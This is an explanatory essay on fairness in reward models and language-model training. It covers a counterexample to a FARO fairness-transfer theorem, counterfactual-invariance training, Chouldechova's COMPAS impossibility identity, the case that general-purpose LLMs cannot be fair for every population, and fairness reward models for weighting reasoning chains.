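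Choi and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that a policy trained on the FARO reward will be at least as fair as one trained on the ordinary reward, apart from a small error. They argue that because a larger difference in reward produces a larger difference in probability, a smaller fairness violation in the reward must produce a smaller one in the policy. The premise is correct for two answers to the same prompt, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a group gap compares answers to different prompts.

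Two groups are enough for a counterexample. Suppose raters choose the recommendation 80% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B, with the same number of comparisons for each group. The reference model again recommends half of each group, and β is 0.1. The constrained reward model is the one that best fits the raters' choices among those that predict them equally well in both groups.

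| | Ordinary reward: A | Ordinary reward: B | Constrained reward: A | Constrained reward: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to raters' choices | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Predicted chance that a rater prefers the recommendation | 80% | 60% | 56% | 67% |
| Trained policy's recommendation rate | over 99.9% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 99.9% |

The constraint equalises the first row, mostly by making the predictions for group A worse, and the gap in recommendations grows from 1.7 points to 9. The theorem would hold if we measured the policy's fairness through the reward it implies, β ln(π/π₀). Differences between implied rewards are the same as differences between rewards in training, so fairness would transfer, but the theorem would then give no information about who gets recommended.

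An earlier draft by Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, *Fairness-Aware Reward Optimization*, stated the theorem "under standard monotonicity assumptions". The 2026 statement omits that condition. The counterexample shows that the condition is needed and can fail in a simple case.

The paper's other result, that training can increase the group gap by at most √(2 · KL), does hold for two groups of equal size. Here KL is the policy's average divergence from the reference model. The limit is too loose to help much. For the policy that recommends 88% of group A and 12% of group B, the maximum gap under this limit is 81 points, and the actual gap is 76.

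### Constraining what the model writes

A developer can avoid the transfer problem by applying the constraint to the policy's outputs. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* does this with pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. The researchers built about 2,500 such pairs and labelled each by whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it shouldn't, training compares the average reward of the model's answers to the two prompts and changes each answer's reward by

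−α × (this prompt's average − the other prompt's average) × (this answer's reward − this prompt's average)

Suppose α is 0.5 and answers to a man score 1 point higher on average than answers to a woman. The adjustment subtracts 0.2 from an answer to the man that scores 0.4 above his average and adds 0.2 to an answer to the woman that scores 0.4 above hers. This encourages better answers to her and discourages better answers to him, so part of the gap may close because answers to him get worse. The ordinary reward still favours good answers to both.

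A difference in averages might also be meaningless, because rewards for different prompts have no common scale. One version of the method therefore rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman and scores both sets under the woman's prompt. It then does the reverse under the man's prompt. Any bonus the reward model attaches to a prompt now affects both sets equally.

The researchers report that their methods reduced differences in the answers while preserving overall quality, and that the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant. They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning had increased differences in quality between groups. Eloundou and colleagues had found less bias in OpenAI's models after reinforcement learning, but they were measuring harmful stereotypes, and training might reduce those while still improving one group's answers more than another's.

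### Constraints that conflict

Someone has to decide which quantity to equalise, because the common measures of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that explains the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending software. Let p be a group's base rate of reoffending. Let precision be the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend, and let the miss rate be the share of reoffenders whom the software labels low-risk. Then

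false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The identity follows from counting the people in a group of N, of whom Np reoffend. Of these, Np(1 − miss rate) are correctly labelled high-risk. Multiplying that number by (1 − precision)/precision gives the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk. Dividing the result by N(1 − p), the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

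Suppose the software has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 500 people, with base rates of 50% and 25%. In the first group, 250 people reoffend and the software labels 200 of them high-risk. A precision of 0.8 means it also labels 50 others high-risk, which is 20% of the 250 who don't reoffend. In the second group, it correctly labels 100 of the 125 reoffenders and wrongly labels 25 others, only 6.7% of the 375 who don't reoffend. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 20% to match the first would mean wrongly labelling 75 people, which would lower the group's precision to 57%.

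In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the identity implies that the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova also calculates the consequences for sentencing. If a high-risk label added a year to every sentence, non-reoffenders in the first group above would serve an average of 49 days longer than non-reoffenders in the second.

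These fairness measures conflict unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, and developers can't tell from the data which measure they should relax. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Hedden doubts that fairness requires most of these measures. Developers could ask people to compare policies and infer which trade-off those people prefer, but the developers would still have to choose whom to ask.

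The same problem appears when the measures are not strictly incompatible. In a test on US census data, Choi and colleagues trained FARO to predict who had a job. The parity constraint reduced the parity gap from 0.037 to 0.007 but barely changed the gap in equalized odds, which went from 0.112 to 0.111. The constraint on equalized odds reduced that gap to 0.073, although the results varied widely between runs.

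### Models with no fixed use

An employer who uses a model only for letters of recommendation can at least say who the applicants are. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the developer of a general-purpose model can't describe the population it will serve. Its users come from many populations and want help with many tasks, and each combination may require comparing different groups and using a different measure of fairness. They cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might serve. The two pools of applicants are a small example, since the same fixed bonus for group B was fair for the first pool and unfair for the second.

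Removing sensitive information doesn't solve the problem. A lender may need to ignore a person's sex, while a doctor may need to know it, and an email about a conflict at work may make no sense without it. Language models can also guess such traits from the way people write.

A model that is fair on its own can still be part of an unfair system. Suppose two programs, each used alone, would approve half of group A and half of group B, so each satisfies demographic parity. If they approve the same people in group A but entirely different people in group B, an employer who requires both approvals will accept half of group A and nobody from group B.

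These arguments count against a guarantee that covers every use, but they don't rule out constraints on particular uses. Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, and want developers to share data on how people use the models. They acknowledge that they didn't develop their claims mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulties, and that nobody has measured how far a model could partly satisfy the existing definitions. They also suggest that a capable model might eventually follow a general instruction to apply the right standard in each context. Until then, a model could repeat its developers' blind spots on a larger scale.

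A practical reply is that one learned standard can improve decisions in several areas. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, had language models write out their reasoning on about 4,400 BBQ questions. GPT-4o-mini labelled each of 255,000 steps as biased or unbiased, and the researchers trained a small model to predict the labels. When another model makes a decision, it writes several chains of reasoning, and chains whose steps the small model scores as fairer get more weight in a vote. If the weights are exp(score/0.1), one chain that scores 0.9 has about ten times the combined weight of two that score 0.6.

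Without further training, this method reduced the difference in false positive rates between black and white defendants in the COMPAS data by 25% to 75%, and accuracy did not fall. It also narrowed gaps in content moderation by up to 40% and in screening job candidates by more than 20%. Scoring individual reasoning steps can therefore reduce group gaps without any constraint on groups, at least when the bias appears in the text. The method didn't eliminate the gaps, and it can't detect a bias that the reasoning leaves out, as in the résumé decisions Karvonen and Marks studied.

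### Learned or specified

In the Lagrangian method, the reward r is learned from raters' comparisons, while the developer chooses the groups, the measure and the permitted gap. A computer then calculates the multiplier μ from the reward, the developer's choices and the pool of applicants. The developer therefore specifies fairness between groups rather than having the model learn it from the comparisons, although the trained model may then produce equal rates without further instruction.

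Hall and colleagues' method is harder to classify. Their model learned from labeled examples, without a written rule for each kind of bias. But GPT-4o-mini produced the labels under instructions to look for stereotypes and other unfair reasoning, so the standard came partly from those instructions and partly from GPT-4o-mini's own training. When three of the researchers checked samples of the labels, they agreed with GPT-4o-mini 75% of the time and with one another 88% of the time.

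Learning quality more accurately may also make a reward model fairer. In Song and colleagues' audit, two of the best-performing reward models had the smallest differences between academic fields relative to their scales.

A model trained under a constraint may also satisfy it in training without learning to satisfy it on new data. Suppose training on the first pool of applicants teaches a policy to recommend anyone in group B with a merit of at least 0.44. The policy satisfies the constraint on that pool, so an audit there would find no gap. When the second pool arrives, it will recommend four people from group B and three from group A, because it learned a lower threshold for group B. To keep the groups equal, the policy would need information about the other applicants, or a developer would have to measure the new gap and retrain it.
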